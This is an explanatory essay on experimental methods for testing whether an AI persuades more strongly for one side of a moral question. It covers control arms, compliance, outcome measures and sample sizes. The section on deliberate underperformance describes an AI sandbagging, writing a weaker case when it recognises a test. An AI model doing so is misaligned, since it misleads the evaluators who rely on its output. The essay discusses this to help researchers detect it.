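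The second advocate needs to write both cases. If the AI writes the case for the side it favours and a person writes the other, researchers also measure the difference in skill between the two writers. Before coaching, the champion debaters in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues were 4.6 points less persuasive than the AI, so having them write only the con case could create an asymmetry of about that size.

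Models with the opposite default view may be hard to find, since most of the models Sauter and Schirmer surveyed leaned the same way. In that case, people who sincerely hold each view can do the writing instead, as long as each person argues both sides. An easier check is to show the AI's case for each side to a committed supporter of that side and ask what it left out. If supporters of one side can name several strong arguments the AI never used, and supporters of the other side can't, the AI probably put unequal effort into the two cases.

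### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. In a both-sides test, the model might recognise that it is being tested and write a weaker case for the answer it disfavours. The case could still be long, fluent and free of hedges, so compliance scores and word counts wouldn't reveal the problem.

There is only indirect evidence that recent models would argue one side less well if they recognised a persuasion test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, and had limited effect on other evaluations. This shows that recognising a test can change what a model does, but not that it would weaken one side of a moral argument.

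Researchers can disguise the test by requesting the same two cases as part of an ordinary task, such as preparing someone for a school debate, and having raters compare the results with the cases from the experiment. If only the con case improves when the request looks ordinary, the model may have put less effort into it during the experiment. The change of setting could also have altered the model's tone, so several settings are worth trying.

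Another check is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to find weaknesses in each case and rewrite it. If one case improves a lot and the other barely improves, that suggests the first draft of the more improved case was below the model's ability. The check will miss a model that holds back in both conversations, which is another reason to use a second advocate.

### What to match and what to leave alone

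If the better moral position has better arguments, the test is meant to detect that difference. Researchers would remove it if they responded to these checks by having the AI rewrite the weaker case until raters judged both equally strong. An asymmetry of zero would then show only that the researchers had made the cases equal.

Matching too little is also a problem, since it is unfair to set a 300-word case against a 100-word one. Anthropic faced a similar choice in its political evaluation. It decided that comparing length alone would miss subtle bias in wording, but that hardly any model would pass if the two replies had to match in too many ways. A persuasion test needs a stricter principle, because some of the differences between the two cases are what it is meant to measure.

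A useful rule is to remove a difference between the AI's two arguments only if an equally skilled advocate who sincerely believed in that side wouldn't have produced it. A sincere and skilled opponent of meat-eating wouldn't refuse to argue or give up after two rounds, so researchers should correct those failures. But a sincere defender of cutting across the course in a marathon would still struggle to find good reasons, so that weakness should stay.

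| Feature of the two cases | What to do |
|---|---|
| Instructions, model settings and fact sheet | Keep them the same, apart from the claim |
| Number of drafts and the method of choosing the best | Keep them the same |
| Length, number of turns and reply speed | Set the same limits and report the averages |
| Refusals, needless hedges and changes of side | Reduce them as far as possible on both sides |
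| Factual claims | Keep both cases to the fact sheet and count any additions |
| Number of distinct moral reasons | Record it without equalising it |
| Rated strength of the arguments | Record it without equalising it |

Length is the hardest to classify, since one case may be shorter because it has fewer good reasons behind it. Padding it to match the other could make it less persuasive. It makes sense to run two versions of the test, one that only caps length and one that also matches the average length of the two sides. If an asymmetry of 5 points falls to 1 when the lengths match, most of it depended on how much the AI wrote. Researchers would then have to check whether the extra text contained more moral reasons or just more words.

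### Analysing unequal compliance

Even in a careful test, the AI will sometimes fail to argue as instructed, and it may fail more often on one side than on the other. Costello and colleagues also had to check, in their experiment on conspiracy theories, how often the AI followed its instructions. Researchers can handle these failures in three ways, and an example shows how much the choice matters.

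Suppose the AI's arguments are equally good on both sides. In each arm, a full argument would move 80% of people by 12 points and the other 20%, who push back, by only 2, for an average of 10. In the pro arm, the AI always makes the full argument. In the con arm, it stops arguing when someone pushes back, and those people don't move at all.

If the analysis uses every assigned conversation, the pro effect is 10 points and the con effect is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so the asymmetry is 0.4 points in favour of the claim. This comparison keeps the benefits of random assignment because it counts everyone in their original group. But it measures the effect of assigning the AI a side, which includes the AI's unwillingness to argue for that side.

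Using only compliant conversations raises the con effect to 12 points, because it removes stubborn people from the con arm but not from the pro arm. The asymmetry is now 2 points against the claim. The comparison isn't fair, even though it includes only real arguments, because the two arms now contain different kinds of people.

Researchers can use only the cases where the AI would have complied on either side. These are the 80% of people who don't push back. The effect on them is 12 points in both arms, which gives the correct asymmetry of zero. But each person hears only one side, so researchers can't directly see whether the AI would have complied on the other.

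Written messages avoid this difficulty because the AI can write both cases before anyone takes part, and the researchers can drop any question on which either case fails. For live conversations, they can use simulated users to find questions on which the AI reliably argues both ways. With either format, they should drop the whole question, and the result then covers only the questions that remain. These may leave out the most one-sided moral issues, where refusals are probably most common.

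If some live conversations still fail, researchers can calculate a range of possible values for the asymmetry. Hackenburg and colleagues used a method called *Lee bounds* to do this when people dropped out at different rates in different groups. Suppose the AI complied with everyone in the pro arm but only 80% in the con arm. The researchers would recalculate the asymmetry twice, once without the 20% of people in the pro arm whose views moved most and once without the 20% whose views moved least. Apart from sampling error, the true asymmetry for people with whom the AI would have complied on either side lies between the two results. This assumes that the AI would comply on the pro side whenever it would comply on the con side.

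The range can be wide. If individual changes in rating follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, removing 20% from one end shifts the average by about 7 points. The asymmetry could be 7 points higher or lower than the estimate from compliant conversations. With a 5% gap in compliance, the uncertainty is about 2 points each way, and with a 2% gap it is about 1. Prior attitudes and other information about the participants can narrow the range. But a test meant to detect an asymmetry of 2 or 3 points needs almost equal compliance from the start, because the analysis can't recover that precision afterwards.

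## Choosing what to measure

Even when the AI argues equally hard for both sides, the result can depend on what researchers count as persuasion. Someone might become less sure that eating well-treated animals is permissible but still believe it is, or decide that it is wrong but keep eating meat. Researchers can choose from at least eight outcomes to measure.

| Outcome | What it captures | Main weakness |
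|---|---|---|
| Change in a 0–100 rating | Any movement, however small | The same number of points can mean different things to different people |
| Switched verdict | Whether people end up with a different answer | Depends on how many people start near the dividing line |
| Confidence | Doubt that leaves the verdict unchanged | Any serious discussion may make people less sure |
| General moral leanings | How much weight people give to rules and to consequences | Different scoring methods can give different results |
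| Judgements of new cases | Whether people apply the argument's principle elsewhere | The principle may imply nothing definite about the new case |
| Behaviour, such as donating | Whether people act on the argument | Also depends on cost and on who already agreed |
| Rating some weeks later | Whether the change lasts | Effects shrink and people drop out |
| Rating after hearing the other side | Whether the change survives a reply | Takes longer, and the order of the two cases matters |

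### Ratings, verdicts and confidence

A 0–100 rating is the most sensitive of these outcomes because it registers small changes in everyone's views. It is also easy to make more precise by averaging several ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their comparison of AI systems with expert persuaders, averaging three such ratings of each policy before the conversation and three after. If each rating has a random error of 12 points and the errors are independent, the average of three has an error of about 7.

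Switched verdicts are easier to interpret. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group. But in a both-sides test, counting switches can make one case look more persuasive than the other even when they are equally persuasive. Suppose the AI moves everyone 10 points toward the side it argues, and in each arm 20% of people start between 40 and 50 on the scale and 5% start between 50 and 60. Then 20% of the pro arm crosses the midpoint, but only 5% of the con arm does.

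People also switch verdicts without hearing an argument. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* asked people to judge the same dilemmas on several occasions. Those who changed their judgement between the first two occasions were more likely than others to change it again by the third. Few of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a case or discussed it. Researchers therefore need to subtract the control arm's switches, just as they subtract its change in ratings.

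People seldom reverse a moral decision after hearing reasons. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, people were more likely to keep their decision than to change it, and their initial decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did.

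A both-sides test that counted only reversals would therefore have few to compare. Asking people for a decision at the start may also make reversals rarer. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* lists several effects that can make people stick to a first decision, including a preference for the status quo and a tendency to like an option more after choosing it. Researchers can reduce these effects by asking for an initial rating instead of a decision, and by collecting it some days before the conversation.

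Confidence needs its own question, because an agreement rating mixes it with the strength of someone's view. A person who answers 70 may be certain that eating these animals is mildly wrong, or may suspect that it is seriously wrong. This matters if any long discussion makes people less sure of their verdict. Most people start near 25 on the claim about meat, so lower confidence would pull their ratings up towards the middle in both arms. A pull of 2 points in both arms would produce a false asymmetry of 4 points, just as agreement bias would. If researchers ask people how sure they are of their verdict, they can see whether confidence fell in both arms.

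### Why ratings of the argument are a poor substitute

Asking people how strong an argument was is easier than measuring their attitudes twice, and some evidence supports this shortcut. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after allowing for imprecise measurement.

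But this correlation across people doesn't show which message is more persuasive, which is what a both-sides test compares. Suppose three people in the pro arm rate the strength of the AI's case 40, 60 and 80, and move 6, 10 and 14 points towards its side. Three people in the con arm rate its case 50, 70 and 90, and move 4, 8 and 12 points. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and movement is about 0.83. Yet the con case has a higher average rating than the pro case (70 against 60) and a smaller average effect (8 points against 10), so the ratings would wrongly suggest that the con case was more persuasive.

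Researchers had measured both the ratings and the persuasive effect of 151 pairs of real messages. The higher-rated message was the more persuasive one in only 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The problem is probably worse for moral arguments. Stanley and colleagues found that people rated the reasons for their own initial decision more favourably than the reasons against it. If most people in a both-sides test already think that eating well-treated animals is permissible, the case for that view will tend to get higher ratings even if it changes nobody's mind. Ratings are still worth collecting because they can help explain a result, but they can't replace a measure of how much people's views change.

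### Deontological and utilitarian leanings

Researchers may want to measure how people reason in general more than their view of one claim. Lyu and colleagues did this by scoring deontological and utilitarian leanings separately. On a single scale from one theory to the other, someone who cares a lot about both rules and consequences would score the same as someone who cares little about either.

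Their method, called process dissociation, uses ten pairs of dilemmas. In an *incongruent* dilemma, a harmful act produces the best overall result, so the two theories conflict. An example is torturing a suspect to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds of people. In the matching *congruent* dilemma, the same kind of harm achieves too little to justify it, so it is wrong under both theories. An example is torturing a suspect to stop a prank with paint.

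The method treats each answer as the result of two steps. With probability U, the person chooses whatever has the best consequences. Otherwise, they reject the harm with probability D because it breaks a rule, and accept it if neither consideration moves them. The share of harmful acts they reject is therefore

congruent: C = U + (1 − U) × D

incongruent: I = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the utilitarian score, and dividing I by 1 − U gives the deontological score:

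U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

For example, someone who rejects the harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 5 of 10 incongruent ones has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If a chatbot persuades them to reject the harm in three more incongruent dilemmas, U falls to 0.1 and D rises only to 0.89. They may care about consequences as much as before, but their utilitarian score drops because they now reject the harm almost as often in incongruent dilemmas as in congruent ones.

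In the first study, people answered all 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with either the deontological or the utilitarian chatbot, and answered them alone again after another two weeks. This study had no control group. The second study had a control group but no initial measurement. Its 274 US participants either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or answered them without a conversation.

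In the second study, the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological leaning (d = 0.77) and lowered their utilitarian leaning (d = −0.75) compared with the control group. Here, d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The utilitarian chatbot raised people's utilitarian leaning (d = 0.67) but barely changed their deontological leaning (d = −0.10).

Whether this counts as an asymmetry depends on which score researchers use. The next table gives the asymmetry for each score, calculated from the averages Lyu and colleagues report. Positive numbers mean that the deontological chatbot moved people further towards its own theory, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

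| Score used | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Each chatbot's effect on the leaning it promoted | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Deontological leaning only | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian leaning only | −0.68 | −0.01 |
| Deontological leaning minus utilitarian leaning | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The two chatbots look equally persuasive when each is judged by its effect on the leaning it promoted. The deontological chatbot looks far more persuasive when only the deontological leaning is measured, and in the first study the reverse is true when only the utilitarian leaning is measured.

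Subtracting one leaning from the other uses all the information, but even this measure gives different results in the two studies. The second study's asymmetry of 0.52 is also uncertain, because with about 90 people per group its margin of error is roughly ±0.6 if the two scores are uncorrelated. The designs may explain part of the disagreement. In the first study, the chatbots' effects can't be separated from the effect of answering the dilemmas again, and in the second, there is no way to check whether the groups started out alike.

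Separate scores can show effects that a combined score misses. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms. This effect did not appear on a single scale between two moral theories.

The scoring method also affects who stays in the analysis. Someone who always gives the utilitarian answer has U = 1, so the formula for D divides zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to remove one such person from the first study and four from the second. In a both-sides test, this problem could exclude the people most persuaded by the utilitarian case, while someone who rejected every harmful act would stay in.

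### Judgements of new cases

In both studies, people discussed the same dilemmas that researchers later scored them on. A higher score might therefore show only that people accepted the chatbot's answers to those 20 dilemmas. To find out whether people had adopted a principle, researchers need to ask about cases the chatbot never mentioned.

Lyu and colleagues did this in the second study by asking people about 11 proposed policies, such as legalising euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and allowing torture in the interrogation of terrorists. They estimated how much each chatbot changed people's support for the policies by changing their moral leanings. By strengthening deontological leanings, the deontological chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest effect on agreement was a drop of 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, for a policy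 guaranteeing the freedom to have an abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect on support for any policy through changes in moral leanings.

This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the groups' policy ratings. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not do the same with moral leanings, so people with stronger deontological leanings may have opposed the policies for some other reason, such as religious belief.

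Another, simpler explanation is that the deontological chatbot, having just argued against a series of harmful acts, may have left people more inclined to say no. All 11 policies were new, so supporting one meant agreeing to a change. Lyu and colleagues had predicted something similar, reasoning that people who want to avoid doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. To separate the effect of a moral principle from general reluctance, researchers could word half the policies as bans or repeals, so that a person who objects to torture has to say yes to ending it.

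The utilitarian result shows another difficulty with new cases. Two people who both want the best overall consequences can disagree about a policy because they expect different consequences. An argument for utilitarianism might therefore change how people reason without changing any policy's average rating. Before running a test, researchers should ask supporters of each side what their principle implies about every new case, and keep only the cases where both sides have a clear answer.

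In the test about meat, an AI in the pro arm might argue that killing a creature with plans for the future wrongs it. People who accept this should also become less willing to say that an owner may painlessly kill a healthy dog before moving house. An AI in the con arm might argue that a painless death doesn't wrong an animal that has had a good life, which implies that the owner may kill the dog.

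### Donations and petitions

Behaviour is an appealing outcome to measure because people have to give something up. Eric Schwitzgebel, Chris McVey and Josh May had repeatedly failed to write philosophical arguments that increased charitable giving, although moving stories about rescued children did increase it. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for a charity, for an argument that worked. Entries had to be fairly dry philosophy, without stories about particular people.

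*Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a contest for arguments that persuade people to give to charity. The organisers received about 100 entries and tested 20 of them on roughly 2,500 people, who each read one argument and then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to donate. The five best arguments went on to a second round, with about 335 readers each, while 471 people read part of a school science text instead. Average donations ranged from $3.32 to $3.98 across the five arguments, compared with $2.58 for the science text.

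The philosophers Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning argument. They explain that a $25 donation can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than one-thousandth as much.

The contest again shows why ratings of an argument are a poor guide to its effect. All five arguments increased donations, but readers rated only the winner significantly better than the science text on questions about their reactions, including how convincing they found it.

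Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, also found that a philosophical argument could increase giving. The argument's effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal showing a child in need. Both experiments are evidence that moral arguments can affect what people do.

If a test measures donations, an argument can do well because it has a vivid example rather than because its reasoning is better. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* tested 90 arguments on 8,982 people. The more effective ones mentioned children, the specific results of a donation, or large benefits at a low cost. Answering counterarguments and appealing to the equality of persons were less predictive of giving.

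The donation measure would also need changes before it could be used in a both-sides test. Nobody in the contest argued for keeping the money. Since readers of the science text gave $2.58, such an argument could have lowered donations by at most that amount, while an argument for giving could have raised them by up to $7.42. Readers would also have had a financial reason to accept the argument for keeping the money. A fairer measure would have people divide a fixed sum between two charities, perhaps one that campaigns against livestock farming and one that helps small livestock farmers, so that either choice would cost them the same.

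The margin of error for each argument in the second round was about 35 cents, which made the margin for the difference between two arguments about 50 cents. The organisers therefore could not tell the five arguments apart. Reducing the margin for the difference to 20 cents would take about 2,000 readers per argument.

Behaviour and attitudes may also respond to different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and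 instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few points. With 15 conditions, the result is still consistent with a true correlation of 0.5. Across 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* found the opposite, that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues found a gap between what people believed and what they were willing to post. Together, these findings suggest that researchers shouldn't assume attitudes and behaviour will match when an AI does the persuading, though they don't show that the two are generally unrelated.

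Attitudes towards the petitions changed mainly among people who did not already support them, whereas signing increased mainly among people who did. If most people already think eating well-treated animals is permissible, the con arm of a both-sides test could therefore have a larger effect on behaviour simply because far more people already agree with it.

### Lasting change and the other side's reply

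Lasting persuasion is more interesting than persuasion that disappears within a day. In their first study, Lyu and colleagues took the shifts that remained after two weeks as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But the dilemmas were the same, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. Teng and colleagues also followed up with people after two weeks in their brief-chatbot study.

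Researchers who want to know whether one side's effect lasts longer have to compare the two sides' declines directly. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian leanings last longer than deontological ones, because only the deontological decline was statistically significant. But the deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16, and that difference is too small to support the claim.

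Most of an effect can vanish over longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after their conversations with AI or expert persuaders, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In their donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. If a persuasion asymmetry of 2 points shrank in the same proportion as the effect on attitudes, only 0.3 points would remain, and researchers would need about 50 times as many people to measure it with the same relative precision. A follow-up after two to four weeks is more realistic, though some people will still drop out. In Lyu and colleagues' first study, 34 of the 160 people did not complete all three stages.

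Letting people hear the other side is a quicker way to test whether a change is robust. After the first conversation and rating, the pro arm hears the AI's case against the claim, the con arm hears its case for the claim, and the control arm has a second unrelated conversation. Everyone then rates the claim again.

In the earlier worked example about meat, the control arm ended at 27, the pro arm at 37 and the con arm at 19. Suppose the pro and con arms then each hear the opposing case, and the pro arm falls to 31 while the con arm rises to 29. The control arm stays at 27. The pro arm has kept 4 points of its 10-point gain, and the con arm has reversed its 8-point drop and is now 2 points above the control arm. Averaging the two arms gives a net movement of 3 points towards the claim and balances any advantage from speaking first or last.

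This outcome partly makes up for the lack of an opponent in a simple both-sides test. A misleading example may impress people until they hear the obvious objection, while a good reason should more often remain convincing afterward. But the second AI has to answer the case people heard, or it may miss its weakest point. Stanley and colleagues' results also suggest that many people will keep their initial view after reading reasons for both options, so the differences may be small.

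### Which outcomes to fix in advance

The best primary outcome is the change in agreement with the claim, averaged over about three 0–100 ratings and measured immediately after the first conversation. This measure is sensitive enough to detect a small asymmetry, can move in both directions, and concerns the exact claim the AI argued about.

One secondary outcome should be people's rating after they have heard the other side, which shows whether the advantage persists after a reply. The other should be their judgements of new cases, with the wording reversed on half of them. Both come closer to measuring whether people found a good reason, but they are less suitable as the primary outcome because they depend on more choices, such as how the AI replies and which new cases the researchers pick. Donations and later follow-ups are worth adding when there is enough money for a large sample.

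Researchers should publish these choices before they collect any data. If they measured all eight outcomes, and each independently had a 5% chance of showing an asymmetry by accident, the chance of at least one false result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If the outcomes were related, the chance would be lower, but still more than 5%. Researchers may also favour the measure that suits their own moral view. In Lyu and colleagues' first study, a supporter of either theory could have picked a score on which their side won easily.

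The published plan should name the outcomes and specify the scoring formula, the timing of each measurement and the rules for excluding participants. Researchers can still correct a mistake later. Lyu and colleagues planned a type of analysis that did not fit the data from their second study, and because the plan was public, they could report the change openly.

The researchers also need to state in the plan what they will conclude if the outcomes conflict. For example, if the pro case wins on the first rating but loses its advantage once people hear the reply, they might commit to reporting that the AI argued more persuasively for the claim when nobody answered it. Without that commitment, they could decide after seeing the results that the reply was unfair or that only the first rating mattered.

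## Estimating the difference between the two sides

With an agreement rating as the primary outcome, researchers can calculate the persuasion asymmetry from the average change in each arm. They subtract the average rating before the conversation from the average after it. All three arms use the same scale, so a positive change always means more agreement with the claim. The asymmetry A is

A = (change in pro arm) + (change in con arm) − 2 × (change in control arm)

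The control arm's change appears twice because researchers measure both the pro effect and the con effect against it.

Suppose average ratings of the claim about meat change by +9 in the pro arm, −4 in the con arm and +1 in the control arm. The pro effect is 9 − 1 = 8 points and the con effect is 1 − (−4) = 5 points, so A is 3 points in favour of the claim. The formula gives the same answer: 9 − 4 − 2 × 1 = 3.

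### Drift and the control arm

The 1-point rise in the control arm is *drift*, a change in ratings that the arguments didn't cause. Without a control arm, researchers would compare a rise of 9 with a fall of 4 and report an asymmetry of 5. That is 2 points too high, because drift adds a point to the rise in the pro arm and takes a point off the fall in the con arm. An estimate of a single persuasive effect without a control arm would be off by only 1 point.

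One source of drift is regression to the mean. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) explains that someone who gives an extreme rating the first time will probably give a less extreme one the second time, even if nothing happens in between. If researchers recruit only people who rate the claim below 30, the average will tend to rise by itself. A control arm corrects for this if they select its members in the same way.

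Control participants should also talk to a chatbot, because 15 minutes of conversation with one may affect ratings whatever the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had theirs chat with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

An experiment on moral advice shows how much the control arm can matter. In the second of three studies in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked 490 people in the UK about everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one), read an AI's advice in favour of one option, and answered again. The published estimates imply that answers rose about 9 points after altruistic advice and fell about 18 after selfish advice.

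A drift of about 4.5 points towards the selfish option, unrelated to the advice, would account for the whole apparent asymmetry of 9 points in favour of selfishness. The study can't measure any such drift because it was designed to answer a different question and had no group without advice.

Landes and colleagues also compared the size of the changes regardless of direction, which averaged 22.2 points after selfish advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice. A both-sides test shouldn't use this measure, because it counts people who moved away from the advice as if they had been persuaded by it.

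### Random assignment and order effects

After the first rating, researchers should randomly assign people to arms separately for each question. Otherwise one question might end up with more people in the pro arm and another with more in the con arm, and a difference between the questions could look like a difference between the sides. They can also group people with similar first ratings and divide each group evenly among the arms.

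A test needs fewer people if each person hears both sides, but the first case can change how they respond to the second. They may be tired by then, or reluctant to change their answer again, or they may already have heard a reply to the second case's main point.

Suppose the pro case moves people by 8 points and the con case by 5 when heard first, but either case has only 60% of that effect when heard second. If everyone hears the pro case first, the con case moves them by 3 points and the asymmetry appears to be 5 points. If everyone hears the con case first, the pro case moves them by 4.8 points and the asymmetry appears to be −0.2 points.

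The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which a random half of the people hear the pro case first and the other half hear the con case first. Averaging the two orders gives 2.4 points. This removes the advantage of going first, but the result is still below the 3 points that people would show if each heard only one case, because the second case each person hears has less effect than it would alone.

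Counterbalancing also can't separate a case's own strength from its effect on the other case. If only the pro case rebuts the other side's main argument in advance, the pro side gains even when the orders are balanced. It is therefore better to calculate A from the first conversation alone. The second conversation can then test whether the change survives a reply.

Discussing one question can also affect people's answers to the next. Someone who has just accepted that killing a creature that has plans wrongs the creature may apply that principle to abortion. If people discuss several questions, researchers should choose unrelated ones, randomise their order, and assign a side separately for each. Hackenburg and colleagues let people return for conversations on other issues, and included the number of earlier conversations in their analysis. They also checked that the AI's advantage over human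 persuaders held in people's first session.

### Why an asymmetry needs more people

The precision of each estimate depends on how much individual changes vary. If each arm has n people and the standard deviation of their changes is s, the variance of each arm's average change is s²/n. A single persuasive effect compares two arms, so its variance is

s²/n + s²/n = 2s²/n

In the formula for A, the control arm's change is multiplied by 2, which multiplies its variance by 4:

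s²/n + s²/n + 4s²/n = 6s²/n

An asymmetry therefore takes three times as many people per arm as a single effect of the same size. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true value has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives

n = 6s² × (2.8/A)²

With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an asymmetry of 3 points takes about 2,100 people per arm, or 6,300 across the three arms. Detecting a single effect of 3 points would take about 700 per arm.

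In practice the gap is wider, because the asymmetry is usually much smaller than the effects themselves. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that the typical size of such a difference depends on the pattern of the underlying effects. The next table assumes s = 20 and a pro effect of 10 points, which would take only 63 people per arm to detect on its own.

| Con effect | Asymmetry | People needed per arm |
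|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 5 | 5 | 750 |
| 7 | 3 | 2,100 |
| 8 | 2 | 4,700 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) makes a similar calculation for an experiment that compares a treatment's effect in two equal groups. The difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, estimating it equally well takes 4² = 16 times as many people. In a both-sides test, estimating an asymmetry half the size of the pro effect takes 12 times as many people per arm as estimating the pro effect equally well.

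Small tests also exaggerate the asymmetries they find. With 63 people per arm, a true asymmetry of 3 points has only about an 8% chance of reaching significance. An estimate would have to be at least 12 points to be significant, which is four times the true value. About one in eleven significant results would also favour the wrong side.

Researchers can recruit fewer participants by making the control arm larger. Because the control arm's change counts twice in A, the most efficient design puts half of the participants in that arm and a quarter in each of the pro and con arms. This reduces the total needed to detect a 3-point difference from about 6,300 to 5,600. With the same number of participants, this design estimates the separate pro and con effects as precisely as equal arms do.

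Dropping the control arm would reduce the number of participants by far more, since two arms of 700 would then be enough. But the 1 point of drift in the earlier example would make the estimate wrong by 2 points, however many people took part.

### Adjusting for the first rating

Even with random assignment, one arm may start with slightly higher ratings than another by chance. Subtracting each person's first rating overcorrects for this because of regression to the mean. Suppose people in the pro arm start 2 points below the others on average, and a difference of 1 point in first ratings predicts a difference of only 0.8 in second ratings. Without any argument, the pro arm would end 1.6 points below the others. Comparing changes would overstate the effect of the pro argument by 0.4 points, and comparing only the second ratings would understate it by 1.6.

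Clifton and Clifton recommend estimating the relationship between the two ratings from the data. For a both-sides test, the equation is

rating after = a + b × (rating before) + p × (pro arm) + c × (con arm)

Here "pro arm" is 1 for people in that arm and 0 for everyone else, and "con arm" works the same way. The control arm is the baseline, so p is the pro effect and c is the con effect with a minus sign. The asymmetry is p + c. In the earlier example, p is 8 and c is −5, which again gives 3. Using raw changes assumes that b is exactly 1, which it rarely is.

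The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise. If first and second ratings vary equally and have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment reduces the number of people needed per arm by 15%, from 2,100 to about 1,800. *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* describes a general consensus that adjusted analysis is preferable to unadjusted analysis in clinical trials. Researchers should name the adjustment in their published plan.

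The equation assumes that an argument has the same average effect on people regardless of their first rating. This is doubtful when some people start near the end of the scale, so researchers may need to transform the scale.

### Questions and participants as random effects

When people rate several questions, the analysis must account for who gave each rating and which question it concerned. Across three of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, or about four each. Treating each conversation as if it came from a different person would make the results look more certain than they were. Their model instead included a *random effect* for each person, which allows for some people tending to give higher ratings than others.

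In a both-sides test, questions need random effects too. Each question needs its own values of p and c as well as its own average rating, because the strength of the two cases may also vary from question to question. Landes and colleagues' first experiment covered six dilemmas, and their model estimated a separate average for each dilemma but a single effect of advice for all six. That is adequate for describing those dilemmas, but it can make a claim about everyday dilemmas in general look too precise.

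The test needs many more people when the analysis allows for differences between questions. Suppose the true asymmetry varies between questions with a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the earlier example about sampling questions. With 60 questions, an 80% chance of detecting an average asymmetry of 3 points then requires about 4,400 people per arm instead of 2,100. With 31 questions or fewer, no number of people would be enough.

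### Showing that two sides are about equal

Researchers sometimes conclude that an AI argues better for one side because its effect is significant only on that side. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this as one reason studies too small to compare two effects so often seem to succeed. Suppose the pro effect is 8 points and the con effect is 5, each with a standard error of 3. Only the pro effect is significant, but the asymmetry is 3 points with a standard error of 5.2, so the test provides almost no evidence that the sides differ.

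A non-significant asymmetry does not prove that the sides are equal, because the study may simply have been too small to detect a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a human with a PhD in philosophy. The researchers describe the two advisors as equally persuasive, but the experiment could have missed a large difference between them. Selfish and altruistic advice led to answers about 14 points apart, and the published figures imply that this gap differed by about 2 points between the advisors, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

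To support a claim of symmetry, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin in advance, for example 3 points in either direction, and treat any asymmetry smaller than that as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests to check whether A is above −3 and whether it is below +3. If both are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that any asymmetry is smaller than 3 points. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for A lies entirely between −3 and +3.

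A result can be significantly different from zero and still be too small to matter. Researchers can also test whether an asymmetry is reliably larger than the margin, which Isager, in *TST Tutorial*, recommends combining with the other tests. With a margin of 3 points, the possible results include these:

| Estimate of A | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −1.5 to 2.5 | The sides are about equally persuasive |
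| 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 1.0 to 3.0 | There is an asymmetry, but it is too small to matter |
| 4.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.4 | There is an asymmetry, which may or may not be large enough to matter |
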